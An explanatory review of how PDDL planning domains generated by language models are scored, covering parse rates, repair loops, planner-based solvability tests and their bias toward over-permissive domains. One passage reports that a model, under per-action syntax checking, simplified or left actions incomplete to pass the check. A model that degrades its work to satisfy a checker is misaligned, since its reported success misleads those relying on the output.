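# Measuring the quality of planning domains written by language models in PDDL

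## Planning domains in PDDL and what makes a generated one correct

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting situation to a desired one. The program that searches for the sequence, called the planner, has no built-in knowledge of robots, warehouses or road traffic, so someone must formally describe which actions exist, what each one requires and what each one changes. The standard language for these descriptions is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a committee chaired by Drew McDermott of Yale published for a planning competition. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues wrote in the manual, *PDDL* (1998), that the language should express the "physics" of a world and leave out advice on how to search for plans. Any planner that follows the standard can therefore read the same files, and users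 can switch planners without changing the description, as *From Capability Models to Automated Planning* (2026) points out.

Writing a domain description has long been a job for human experts and is one of the few manual steps left in planning, according to *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* (Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024). Language models can now attempt it from plain text, which varies in how much detail it gives. In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026), the model receives an overall account of the setting, descriptions of some of the relevant facts, and a description of every action, which may or may not state the action's conditions and effects. The generated file can look right and still contain a wrong line. Researchers have devised several measures of the quality of these files, but the measures often disagree,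 partly because they are based on different definitions of a correct file.

### Domains, problems and plans

PDDL divides a planning task between two files. The domain file, or domain, lists the predicates and actions of a world. The problem file gives the objects, the initial state and the goal of one task in that world. Many problem files can share one domain. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) describes this separation as an early design decision in the language.

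A predicate is a template for a fact. For example, at(b,r), "ball b is in room r", becomes a fact when a particular ball and room replace b and r. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Any fact not in the set is false, so a state doesn't have to list the rooms where a ball is not. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before an agent may take it. It also has add effects, the facts it makes true, and delete effects, the facts it makes false. PDDL writes a delete effect by putting "not" in front of the fact.

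In the following domain, a robot with one gripper moves between rooms and carries one ball at a time. Names that begin with a question mark are variables.

```
(define (domain one-gripper)
  (:requirements :strips :typing :equality :negative-preconditions)
  (:types room ball)
  (:predicates (at-robot ?r - room)
               (at ?b - ball ?r - room)
               (free)
               (carry ?b - ball))

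  (:action move
    :parameters (?from ?to - room)
    :precondition (and (at-robot ?from) (not (= ?from ?to)))
    :effect (and (at-robot ?to) (not (at-robot ?from))))

  (:action pick
    :parameters (?b - ball ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (at ?b ?r) (at-robot ?r) (free))
    :effect (and (carry ?b) (not (at ?b ?r)) (not (free))))

  (:action drop
    :parameters (?b - ball ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (carry ?b) (at-robot ?r))
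    :effect (and (at ?b ?r) (free) (not (carry ?b)))))
```

In the problem file, the robot starts in room A, the ball is in room B, and the goal is for the ball to be in room A.

```
(define (problem fetch-ball)
  (:domain one-gripper)
  (:objects A B - room  ball1 - ball)
  (:init (at-robot A) (at ball1 B) (free))
  (:goal (at ball1 A)))
```

One rule governs everything that can happen here. An action a applies in a state s if all its preconditions are in s, and the state after it is

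s′ = (s minus the delete effects of a) plus the add effects of a.

Facts that the action does not mention stay the same. The term (not (= ?from ?to)) restricts the choice of rooms so that the robot cannot "move" to the room it is already in. Ghallab and colleagues use the same restriction for a briefcase in their first example. Without it, a move from A to A would change nothing, because deletions come before additions and the action would delete at-robot(A) and then add it back.

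Four actions solve the problem:

| Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | at-robot(A), at(ball1,B), free |
| move(A,B) | at-robot(B), at(ball1,B), free |
| pick(ball1,B) | at-robot(B), carry(ball1) |
| move(B,A) | at-robot(A), carry(ball1) |
| drop(ball1,A) | at-robot(A), at(ball1,A), free |

Fox and Long distinguish executable action sequences from valid plans. A sequence is executable if each action's preconditions hold when that action is applied. It is a valid plan if the goal also holds at the end. For example, going to room B and coming back without the ball is executable, but it is not a valid plan for fetching the ball.

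A planner takes the two files and looks for a valid plan. A plan validator has the easier job of checking an existing plan. It applies the rule action by action, then checks whether the final state satisfies the goal. The usual validator is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) report in *VAL* that the tool checked several thousand plans from competitors in the third International Planning Competition. It also let people test their understanding of the language, since few read a formal semantics in full detail. *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning* (Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) defines a weaker checker alongside the validator, which tests whether a sequence of actions is executable but ignores the goal.

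A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid. This guarantee is the reason for combining language models with planners, but it holds only relative to the domain the planner receives. According to Mahdavi and colleagues, the plan is certain to work if the translation from text into PDDL is accurate. If the translation is wrong, the planner still reasons correctly, but about a different domain from the one described. *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning* (McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati, 2017) gives flawed plans and no plans at all as the two likely results. Scoring the domain helps show how far the guarantee can be relied on before anyone acts on a plan.

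### Three altered copies of the robot domain

Both of those results, and a third case in which an error has no consequence whatever, come from changing a single term in the robot domain. These are the changed lines:

```
; version A: pick no longer requires (at-robot ?r)
:precondition (and (at ?b ?r) (free))

; version B: drop also requires (free)
:precondition (and (carry ?b) (at-robot ?r) (free))

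; version C: pick also adds (at-robot ?r)
:effect (and (carry ?b) (at-robot ?r) (not (at ?b ?r)) (not (free)))
```

In version A, the robot can pick up a ball from another room. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will fetch the ball in two actions, pick(ball1,B) and drop(ball1,A), while the robot stays in room A. The original domain rules out the first action because the robot is not in B. Version A still allows everything the original robot could do, since removing a precondition doesn't rule out any actions. A domain like this is over-permissive, meaning that it allows action sequences that the reference domain forbids. The reference domain, or reference, is the human-written domain that researchers take as correct, which here is the original robot domain. They score the generated domain, which the language model wrote, against this reference.

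A missing delete effect can cause the same problem. If the move action did not delete at-robot(from), the robot would be in both rooms after one move and could pick up balls in either. *Automated Generation of Robotic Planning Domains from Observations* (2021) describes a similar case in a domain that a program, not a language model, derived from watching demonstrations. Reaching for a cube made it graspable, but reaching for a second cube did not make the first one ungraspable. The planner therefore sometimes proposed reaching for two cubes in a row and then grasping the first. This plan was valid in the domain, but the grasp failed in execution because the hand was no longer at the first cube.

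In version B the robot can pick up and carry the ball, but it can never put it down. Dropping the ball requires the robot to be carrying it and to have a free gripper at the same time. Picking up the ball deletes "free" and adds "carry", and only dropping the ball would restore "free". The goal of having the ball in room A is therefore unreachable, and a planner will find no plan for a task that takes four actions in the reference domain. Version B is over-restrictive, meaning that it forbids action sequences that the reference allows.

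The fault in version B is harder to see than an outright contradiction, such as McCluskey and colleagues' example of a truck-loading action that requires the parcel both to be at a location and not to be there. No state could satisfy that precondition. Version B has no such contradiction, and the drop would even be possible if a problem file began with the robot both carrying the ball and free. Those two facts exclude each other only because of how the initial state and the other actions work together. PDDL has few constructs for declaring such exclusions, a weakness that McCluskey and colleagues single out, so the file contains no statement that a gripper is either free or full. Language models do produce preconditions that nothing can satisfy. *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models* (2024) describes checks for them and notes that a file can be valid PDDL while its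 goal stays unreachable.

A domain can have both faults at once. If a file combines version A's pick action with version B's drop action, the robot can pick up balls from a distance but cannot release them.

Version C behaves exactly like the original. Its pick action adds at-robot(r), but this changes nothing because the fact must already be true for the action to apply, and the action does not delete it. Oswald and colleagues note more generally that some preconditions and effects can be added or removed without changing an action's meaning. Some formal treatments exclude such redundancy by definition. For instance, *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) requires that no action add a fact that is among its own preconditions. The extra effect in version C is harmless only because at-robot(r) is also a precondition. If the same effect were added to version A, which lacks that precondition,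 picking up a ball in another room would put the robot in both rooms at once.

### What counts as correct

Version C is wrong if a correct domain must have the same text as the reference, but correct if it only has to behave the same way. A third standard is whether the domain is good enough for the tasks someone wants to solve with it. Each standard has its defenders, and readers can interpret a score only if they know which standard it is based on.

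A generated domain has the same text as the reference if each action has the same preconditions and effects as its counterpart. This standard is easy to apply and shows where the two domains differ. It also predates language models. McCluskey and colleagues recount that LAMP's developers judged their system, which learns domains from example plans, by counting the predicates it missed relative to a hand-written domain. They add that finding sound ways to measure the difference between two domains remained future work.

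Correctness is hard to judge because the same world can be described in many ways. Modellers may call the same predicate "carry" or "holding". They may declare rooms as a type, or use a predicate room(r) as a precondition of every action. They may omit "free" and have the pick action check that the robot is carrying no ball, or treat the gripper as another place where a ball can be. They may also legitimately differ in how much detail they leave out. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) asks language models for simplified versions of detailed domains, and has human experts review the results because there may be more than one correct way to simplify a domain and automating that part of the judgement would be hard.

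A reference domain is only one of these possible descriptions. McCluskey and colleagues measure accuracy against the requirements, meaning whatever the people who commissioned the system wanted from it, and observe that when the requirements are informal, the check is informal too. Using a reference domain in place of the requirements lets a program do the comparison, but the reference may specify details that the text left open. If the plain-text description omits the rule that the robot may not move from a room to itself, a generated domain without that condition is faithful to the text but differs from a reference that includes it.

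Comparing behaviour avoids the problem that the same domain can be written in many ways. Under this standard, a generated domain is correct if, from the same starting states, it allows exactly the action sequences that the reference allows and they reach the same goals. Version C passes, but version A fails because it allows extra sequences, and version B fails because it lacks some. McCluskey and colleagues define a closely related property called completeness. For a given problem, every plan that the domain yields must be an acceptable solution in the requirements, and every acceptable solution must correspond to a plan that the domain yields. Version A violates the first condition because its two-action plan is not acceptable, and version B violates the second because it does not yield the acceptable four-action plan.

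Whether a generated domain counts as correct can depend on how strictly it is compared with the reference. Shrinah and colleagues, whose tool can formally prove many pairs of domains equivalent, count two domains as functionally equivalent if they solve the same set of problems, even when the solutions differ. Suppose that the robot always starts in exactly one room. Wherever version A allows it to pick up a ball at a distance, the robot in the reference domain can walk to the ball, pick it up and walk back, ending in the same state. On all such problems, version A therefore solves exactly what the reference solves, but its shorter plans, which skip the walking, do not work. (The two domains would differ on a problem file that placed the robot in no room.) This definition is too lenient for anyone who means to carry the plans out, and the comparison must then include the action sequences.

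Comparing sequences requires some agreement between the two domains on names and parameters, because a plan written for one must make sense in the other. Oswald and colleagues get this agreement by giving the language model the reference domain's predicates. They acknowledge that this assumes more than earlier work did, but accept it because it allows fully automatic evaluation. The benchmark in *PDDLCoder* (2026), NL-pddlgym, instead pairs 23 domains with plain-text descriptions that deliberately omit the predicates, so that many encodings are legitimate. The paper therefore makes no claim about whether a generated domain is equivalent to the original, and the benchmark tests only whether the plans for given problems work. A direct comparison with the reference can establish less when the language model has more freedom to choose its predicates.

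NL-pddlgym tests whether a domain is fit for the tasks at hand. Vallati and McCluskey argue in *A Quality Framework for Automated Planning Knowledge Models* that this standard suits planning especially well. Conceptual models in general are built for many reasons, some of them vague, whereas a planning domain has one known purpose, which is to enable a planner to generate plans with the characteristics its users need. Fitness therefore also depends on the planner and its resources. McCluskey and colleagues call a domain operational for a particular planner if that planner produces an acceptable solution within acceptable limits of time and memory. In their work on urban traffic control, a more efficient encoding considerably widened the range of problems that the same planner could solve. A domain that behaves exactly like the reference can therefore still be unfit if its encoding makes the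 search too slow.

Conversely, a domain can be wrong and still work, and this case matters more for scoring. McCluskey and colleagues note that one could add an action that misrepresents the world but never interferes with the solutions of the required problems. Version B works for any task that ends with the robot holding a ball. A copy of the robot domain without the ban on moving from a room to itself is strictly over-permissive under the definition, but a planner looking for the shortest plan would never include such a move because it achieves nothing.

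Version A is less dependable because its fitness can depend on how the planner breaks a tie. If the robot starts in room B, beside the ball, and the goal is still to have the ball in room A, the sensible plan is to pick up the ball, move to A and drop it there. Version A also allows the robot to move to A first, pick up the ball from a distance and drop it. Both plans have three actions, so a planner that minimises length may return either one. The first plan works in the reference domain, but the second fails there when the robot tries to pick up the ball.

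## Checking that a domain parses

Before a planner can use a domain, a parser has to read the file and extract its predicates and actions. If the file breaks the rules of PDDL, the parser rejects it, usually with an error message. The parse rate is the share of generated domains that a parser accepts. Several papers call it "executability", although a file can parse even if it contains no action that an agent could take.

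The brackets in a PDDL file must balance, and every name inside an action must agree with the declarations at the top of the file. Any one of these changes to the robot domain could lead to rejection:

| Change | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|
| `(at ?b ?r` | A closing bracket is missing |
| `(holding ?b)` in the drop action | The file declares no predicate called "holding" |
| `(at ?b)` | "at" takes two arguments |
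| `(carry ?r)` | "carry" takes a ball, and ?r is a room |
| `:equality` deleted from the requirements line | The move action uses "=", which needs that flag |

Requirement flags, in the last row, list the language features that a domain uses.

These checks only compare one part of the file with another. They don't apply an action to a state, or compare the file with the text the language model started from. Versions A, B and C therefore all parse. Version A lacks a precondition, but PDDL doesn't require any particular precondition. The extra terms in versions B and C are declared predicates with the right number and type of arguments.

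In practice, many faulty domains parse. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2WORLD*, built a benchmark of 103 human-written domains, each with a plain-text description that lists the predicates and actions but leaves out the preconditions and effects. They set two domains aside as worked examples and checked by hand what Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote for the other 101. Only 24 were correct; 12 failed to parse, and 65 parsed but contained what they call semantic errors. A few of those errors were harmless differences like the one in version C, but most were real faults, and the most common was leaving something out.

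### Parse rates before and after repair

The most detailed comparison of parse rates is *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, 2026), which tested nine language models on about 100 Text2World domains. Each model worked in three pipelines. In the whole-domain pipeline, the model writes the entire file at once. In the per-action pipeline, it writes one action at a time, and in the per-part pipeline, it writes each action's parameters, preconditions and effects in separate steps. If the parser rejected the finished file, the model got the file back with the error message and tried again, up to three times.

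Before any repair, the average parse rate was 32.4 percent for the whole-domain pipeline, 64.9 percent for the per-action pipeline and 61.1 percent for the per-part pipeline. After three rounds of repair, the rates were 87.0, 93.3 and 92.7 percent. Smaller models gained most from writing in steps. GPT-4.1 mini's first attempts parsed 24 percent of the time when it wrote whole domains and 67 percent when it wrote one action at a time.

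Part of the whole-domain pipeline's initial deficit came from missing requirement flags, which have little to do with modelling. That pipeline relied on the language model to write the flags, and the model often omitted them, while a program filled them in for the other two pipelines. Tantakoun and colleagues point out that software can often work out the flags from the rest of the file, and recommend doing so.

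They sort the errors into three classes. Syntax errors include stray tokens and missing flags. Declaration errors are undeclared names or names that clash. The paper calls the third class "semantic", but it consists of wrong types and wrong argument counts, which a parser can detect, and has nothing to do with whether the domain describes the right world. These are the counts across all nine models:

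| Pipeline | Stage | Syntax | Declaration | Types and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-domain | Before repair | 531 | 35 | 40 |
| | After three rounds | 88 | 17 | 58 |
| Per-action | Before repair | 175 | 105 | 35 |
| | After three rounds | 43 | 10 | 40 |
| Per-part | Before repair | 203 | 113 | 33 |
| | After three rounds | 42 | 9 | 31 |

Models repaired most of the syntax and declaration errors, but type and argument errors hardly declined, and in two pipelines they rose. One likely reason is that the checker reports only one problem at a time. The counts before repair come to about one error per rejected file, so a missing flag can hide a type error further down until the model adds the flag. A file with four separate mistakes can use up all three repair rounds and still fail.

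Name clashes often occurred because models added types where the reference had none. For example, if a description lists a predicate room(r) and the model also declares a type called "room", the checker reports an error because the name is used twice. Models tended to respond by renaming the type, though they could have deleted it.

### How the choice of parser affects the rate

Programs that check PDDL differ in how much they check and how clear their error messages are. Hu, Chen and colleagues used a library called Tarski. If a domain uses a crate where a surface is required, Tarski's error message includes the variable, the expected type and the actual type. Tantakoun and colleagues switched to a library called PDDL, whose message also includes the predicate, the action and the faulty line, and they numbered the lines of the file. With the whole-domain pipeline, the parse rate of OpenAI's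 o3-mini after three repairs was 91.0 percent, compared with 84.2 percent in the original study. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 89.1 to 93.0 percent.

The clearer messages probably don't account for all of the gain, because the newer study also put two worked examples in its prompts, while the original figures come from prompts without any. Hu and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 with two examples and got 90.1 percent, so a fairer comparison puts that model's gain at about 3 points.

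Before repair, however, the newer study had the lower parse rate. DeepSeek-R1's first attempts, with two examples in the prompt, parsed 69.3 percent of the time in the original study and 42.0 percent in the newer one. Stricter checking is a plausible cause. On its own, the PDDL library missed undeclared predicates, wrong argument counts and wrong types inside actions, so Tantakoun and colleagues added checks for these. They also dropped one human-written domain from the benchmark because its heavy use of the reserved word "object" did not suit their validator. A rejection can therefore reflect the limits of the parser, and parse rates from studies with different parsers are not directly comparable.

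### What repair leaves unrepaired

An error message identifies a line that breaks a rule, but several changes may satisfy the rule. Suppose a model writes the robot's drop action with the precondition holding(b), but the file does not declare the predicate "holding". Replacing "holding" with "carry" gives the correct action. Declaring "holding" as a new predicate also satisfies the parser, but no action makes it true, so the robot can never drop a ball. Deleting the precondition also works, but then the robot can drop balls that it isn't carrying. All three repairs count equally towards the parse rate.

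The published results give some idea of how good the repaired domains are. Tantakoun and colleagues score preconditions with component F1, which measures how closely the terms of each action match those of the reference. In the whole-domain pipeline, the average for preconditions rose from 23.1 to 57.1 percent during repair, which looks like a large improvement in modelling. However, the F1 scores never exceed the parse rate, and for several models the predicate score equals it exactly, which suggests that a domain that fails to parse counts as zero. If so, dividing the precondition score by the parse rate gives the average among the domains that parsed. The paper does not report the last three columns of this table, which come from that calculation:

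| Pipeline | Precondition F1, before and after repair (%) | Average among parsed domains, before | Average among parsed domains, after | Average among repaired domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-domain | 23.1, 57.1 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Per-action | 48.4, 64.1 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Per-part | 46.2, 63.6 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The average score among parsed domains fell in every pipeline, so the published scores rose only because more files were counted. The last column divides the gain in F1 by the gain in parse rate. This treats the scores of domains that parsed at the first attempt as unchanged, which is reasonable because the repair loop runs only on rejected files.

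Selection could explain why repaired domains score lower. A domain with many types and complicated actions is more likely to contain parsing errors and wrong preconditions. Such domains enter the parsed set only after repair and lower its average score, even if the repair does no harm.

Repair can also damage a domain. The model receives only the faulty file and the error message, without the original description, and Tantakoun and colleagues report that the corrected file can depart from the description's meaning. Using GPT-4.1, they also tried checking the syntax after every action in the per-part pipeline. The final parse rate rose from less than 90 percent to 95 percent, but precondition F1 fell from 62.9 to 58.4 percent. The extra parsed domains are unlikely to explain the fall in F1, because each one adds to the total or leaves it unchanged. Tantakoun and colleagues attribute the fall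 to the model simplifying its actions or leaving them incomplete to pass the check.

In a further experiment, a second language model reviewed each action for missing or unnecessary terms. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reviewer, the parse rate rose from 95 to 97 percent, while precondition F1 dropped from 65.9 to 55.2 percent. The reviewers often recommended removing predicates that the action needed. The removal of needed predicates is also how version A differs from the original robot domain.

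Other repair methods do less harm. In *AGENT2WORLD* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 mini reached a parse rate of 78.2 percent on Text2World with three rounds of parser feedback, and 79.2 percent as an agent that could run code, call validators and search the web. Its precondition F1 was 49.3 percent with parser feedback and 60.1 percent as an agent. Selection and damage probably both lower the scores of repaired domains, but these averages cannot show how much each contributes.

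### Consistency checks beyond parsing

Some automatic checks test more than a parser does and still need no reference domain. An early example is *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, from 2024, in which GPT-4 wrote a domain and a problem file together in JSON, a more common data format. A program then converted them to PDDL, which avoided many syntax errors. Most of the checks were ones a strict parser would also make, and wrong types and undeclared parameters made up nearly two thirds of the errors found.

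One check flagged any fact in the initial state that no action uses as a precondition, and another flagged any goal fact that no action adds. For example, if the robot's drop action failed to add at(b,r), no plan could move the ball to room A, and the second check would detect the omission without a search. Such errors were rare, at 1.5 and 0.2 percent of the total. A later stage used a planner to look for actions that could never apply and actions that the plan didn't use.

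The results depended heavily on the domain. In five runs on Gripper, a competition domain much like the robot example, GPT-4 made about 11 errors per run and corrected them in two or three rounds, and the planner always found a plan. On Tyreworld, which is about changing a wheel, GPT-4 began with about 119 errors per run, and in four of the five runs the planner could not reach the final goal.

Checks that consider one fact at a time pass all three versions of the robot domain. In version B, "free" and "carry" can each be true separately, and a program finds the fault only by working out that they can never be true together. The fault in version A is even harder to catch because the domain is consistent. Its robots can pick up balls from another room, and only the description or a reference shows that this is wrong.

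### Uses of the parse rate

The main argument for the parse rate is that it can be measured quickly and without human involvement. In *CVE2AP* (2026), which generates PDDL descriptions of attacks on computer systems, checking the syntax and looking for a plan together take milliseconds per domain. The check needs no reference, so developers can run it on a domain that nobody has modelled before, and the language model can use the error message as a starting point for repairs. Most other automatic tests also require a domain that parses, since a planner or a program that compares actions must be able to read the file. An exception is the similarity of the raw text to the reference, which Tantakoun and colleagues compute even for domains that fail to parse.

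However, a high parse rate is weak evidence of quality, and a developer can guarantee one by design. One pipeline in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* builds domains so that they are always valid PDDL. The paper also notes that syntax feedback gives the model no information about how well the domain fits its description.

Some recent models already reach the maximum parse rate. In August 2026, *PDDLCoder* tested six models with downloadable weights, which had access to a parser and a planner and wrote both a domain and a problem file for each of 106 tasks. All 106 pairs of files from DeepSeek v4 Flash parsed, so its 11 failures came at later stages. Without the tools, 12 of its pairs failed to parse. With the tools, the parse rate was 92.5 percent for Gemma 4, 37.7 percent for GLM 4.7 Flash and 6.6 percent for Llama 4 Scout. Llama 4 Scout often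 failed because it kept trying the same invalid edit until its budget ran out.

The size of the input can also affect whether a model writes a valid file. In *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026), which concerns planning the synthesis of chemicals, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and the Gemini models mostly kept producing valid files as the inputs grew. Qwen models wrote incomplete or invalid files once there were more than 500 reactions to describe.

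A low parse rate may also reflect a failure to follow instructions. *AlgoPilot* (2026) recorded 941 cases in which Qwen3-Coder, prompted to answer directly, produced no usable PDDL files. In 856 of them, it had written Python instead. By contrast, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues found that 96 to 100 percent of GPT-5 mini's domains parsed on *ALPSBench*, a set of newly written domains, but at most 5 of the 16 that could be tested were equivalent to the reference.

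## Checking that a planner finds a plan

Once a domain parses, a planner can try to solve problems with it. If the planner finds a plan, the domain allows at least one sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal, which parsing alone cannot show. Papers report such results as "solve rate", "planner success rate", "executability" or "semantic accuracy". These names refer to different tests, and a domain can pass one while failing another.

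### Three tests

Solvability measures whether a planner finds a plan when given the generated domain and a problem file. It requires no reference domain. End-to-end success also requires the plan to work in the reference domain or in a simulator of the environment. The reference-plan test instead takes plans that work in the reference domain and checks whether they also work in the generated one, so it needs a set of such plans and a validator, but no planner.

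On the ball-fetching task, the planner gets a different result with each altered copy of the robot domain. With version A, it finds a two-action plan in which the robot picks up the ball while it is in a different room from the ball. With version B it finds no plan, and with version C it finds the correct four-action plan.

| Test | Needs, besides problem files | Version A | Version B | Version C |
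|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvability | A planner | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| End-to-end success | A planner, and a reference domain or simulator | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Reference-plan test | Plans that work in the reference | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Version A passes the reference-plan test because it still allows the four actions of the correct plan. Only end-to-end success reveals its fault.

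*SPAR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies all three tests to 30 domains about drones, with nine problems for each. It calls solvability "executability", end-to-end success "feasibility" and the reference-plan test "interpretability". Most papers report fewer of these tests. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports solvability as "planner success rate", counted only among the files that parse. Mahdavi and colleagues report end-to-end success as "solve rate", averaged over ten tasks per domain. *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation* (Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang, 2025) calls end-to-end success "semantic accuracy" and checks each plan with VAL against the reference domain and problem file.

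*PDDLCoder* also measures end-to-end success, but in simulators. Its language model chooses the parameters of each action, so a plan may not fit the simulator's format. For example, the generated domain's move action might take both the old and the new room as parameters, while the simulator's takes only the new one. A second language model therefore rewrites the plan before the simulator runs it, and a rewriting error would count against the domain even if the domain was correct.

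### Why solvability favours permissive domains

Removing a precondition or a delete effect from a domain cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable if all preconditions and goals are positive, meaning that they only require facts to be true. Any plan that solved the problem in the original domain still solves it in the changed one.

Suppose that the actions a₁, …, aₙ solve a problem in the original domain and pass through the states s₀, …, sₙ. Remove any preconditions and delete effects from the domain, and run the same actions from the same initial state. Call the new states t₀, …, tₙ. Every action still applies, and each new state contains all the facts of the old one:

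1. At the start, t₀ and s₀ are the same state.
2. Suppose that tᵢ₋₁ contains every fact in sᵢ₋₁. The remaining preconditions of aᵢ were all true in sᵢ₋₁, so they are true in tᵢ₋₁ and the action applies. It adds the same facts as before and deletes no others than before, so tᵢ contains every fact in sᵢ.
3. By repeating the second step, tₙ contains every fact in sₙ, including all the goal facts.

The old plan therefore still works, and there may be new ones. Extra add effects don't break the old plan either, for the same reason. Many planners use this property to guide their search by ignoring delete effects to quickly estimate how far away the goal is.

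For a developer, this means that loosening a domain can raise its solvability but never lower it. In the extreme case, an action has no preconditions and adds the goal. Deleting both preconditions of the robot's drop action is enough:

```
(:action drop
  :parameters (?b - ball ?r - room)
  :precondition ()
  :effect (and (at ?b ?r) (free) (not (carry ?b))))
```

The planner can now solve the task with the single action drop(ball1,A), though the robot never picked up the ball. Any goal about where balls should be takes at most one action per ball, so this domain gets a perfect solvability score on every problem file with such a goal. It also passes the reference-plan test on all of these files, because the proof covers any plan that works in the reference domain.

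The argument for delete effects fails if a domain has negative preconditions or goals. Suppose a modeller replaces "free" with "carrying", and lets the robot pick up a ball only when "carrying" is false. If the drop action then loses its delete effect, "carrying" remains true after the first ball and the robot can never pick up a second. Similarly, the robot cannot reach the goal "ball1 is not in room B" if the pick action no longer deletes the ball's old location. Removing a precondition is safe even in these domains, because each action in the old plan still leads to the same state. The condition (not (= ?from ?to)) in the robot domain does not affect the argument, because it compares two room names and no action can change the result.

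A planner may also fail to find an existing plan in time. Removing preconditions lets more actions apply in each state, which can make the search much larger, so the planner could time out on a problem that it solves with the reference domain. *PDDLCoder* stops each planner run after one minute or 4 GB of memory, whereas Jiang and colleagues allow 30 minutes and 30 GB, so the same domain could count as solvable in one study and unsolvable in another.

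### What happens when terms are missing

Mahdavi and colleagues removed up to ten randomly chosen preconditions and effects from the original domains of 15 environments, then ran a planner on the original problem files. With one precondition or effect removed, the planner failed to find a plan in 14 percent of cases on average. With three removed, it failed in about 30 percent.

The experiment was meant to show that PDDL is brittle, since one small omission can make the search fail. It also shows how many faults a solvability check misses. The planner still found a plan after 86 percent of single omissions, and in about 70 percent of cases with three terms removed.

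The proof implies that losing a precondition or a delete effect cannot remove a plan in a simple domain with only positive preconditions and goals. Apart from searches that ran out of time, the failures should therefore come from lost add effects.

The robot domain is small enough to check every case. Its three actions have 15 terms: seven preconditions, four add effects and four delete effects. The table shows the results of removing each term in turn and running a planner to look for the shortest plan for fetching the ball.

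| Result | Number | Missing term |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 3 | move: adds at-robot(to); pick: adds carry; drop: adds at |
| A plan that fails in the reference | 5 | pick: requires at, requires at-robot; drop: requires carry, requires at-robot; move: deletes at-robot(from) |
| A plan that works in the reference | 7 | move: requires at-robot(from), requires different rooms; pick: requires free, deletes at, deletes free; drop: deletes carry, adds free |

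The solvability check detects three of the 15 omissions, all of them missing add effects. The reference-plan test detects the same three, because the correct four-action plan still works in the other 12 domains. End-to-end success detects eight.

Most of the seven undetected omissions are real faults, but this problem is too easy to expose them. With two balls to fetch from room B, end-to-end success detects four more. A robot that doesn't need a free gripper, or whose gripper stays free when it picks something up, will carry both balls at once. If dropping a ball doesn't free the gripper, the robot can't fetch the second one. If dropping a ball doesn't delete "carry", the robot can put the first ball down in room B, pick up the second, and then drop both in room A.

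Adding a third room exposes another fault. If the move action doesn't require the robot to be in the room it leaves, a robot in room A can "move" from room C to room B. It is then in A and B at once, and can pick up the ball in one and drop it in the other. An end-to-end score therefore depends on the problem files chosen as well as on the domain.

Random omissions only roughly approximate the mistakes language models make. Models also add wrong terms, and extra preconditions or delete effects can make a problem unsolvable. Mahdavi and colleagues expect a higher failure rate in practice for this reason, and because the model often has to write the problem file too.

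### Choosing and repairing domains with a planner

A bias in a score matters more when a system uses the score to decide which domains to keep. Suppose a system revises a domain until the planner can solve enough problems. If the domain has only positive preconditions and goals, deleting a needed precondition never lowers the score, and restoring one never raises it. The system will therefore tend to keep domains that allow actions they should forbid, unless another check counteracts the bias.

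*UniDomain* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for household robots, which derives a small domain from each of 12,393 videos of robots handling objects. These domains have no human-written reference, so a language model writes five test problems of increasing difficulty for each one. If the planner solves fewer than three, the language model revises the domain using the planner's output. The model is given only the predicates when it writes the test problems, so it cannot adjust them to suit faulty actions. A domain with version A's fault would still pass easily.

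UniDomain has a second check that could detect the fault. Another language model reads the plan for the hardest problem the planner solved and looks for steps that defy common sense, such as picking up an object hidden behind another. If it finds one, the domain goes back for revision. The system repeats both checks up to five times and discards the domain if it still fails. The language model would probably detect a robot picking up a ball in another room, but only if that happens in the one plan it reads.

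*PDDLCoder* gives its language model a similar reviewer, which sees the plain-text description and the plan but not the PDDL files. In Ring and Peg, one of its test domains, a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs. Language models often produce plans that move a ring while another ring is on top of it. The description never states that this is impossible, so the generated domain may lack a precondition that forbids it, and the planner then includes the move in its plan. The reviewer can point out that the move is physically impossible and suggest a correction.

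The reliability of such reviewers is uncertain. When Hu and colleagues asked a language model to detect semantic errors in generated domains, it was right 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Rosa, Santos and colleagues, in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, compared GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts on 24 generated problem files with their own and found agreement on 13. Both studies used language models to judge PDDL files. Spotting an absurd step in a plan may be easier, and newer models may do better at both tasks.

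Solvability can also be used to choose training examples. Jiang and colleagues trained models to write problem files for domains that were already correct, partly by showing them pairs of good and bad answers. The good answer was the reference file, and the bad answer was an altered copy that was either unsolvable or had a much worse plan. An alteration that made the task easier, such as an extra road between two cities, would meet neither condition, so the model would never see this kind of mistake labelled as bad. Combined with repair, the training raised the share of parsed files that the planner could solve from 9.7 to 80.7 percent for Llama 3.1-8B. Agreement with the reference plans rose by a similar amount, so easier problems can't explain most of the gain.

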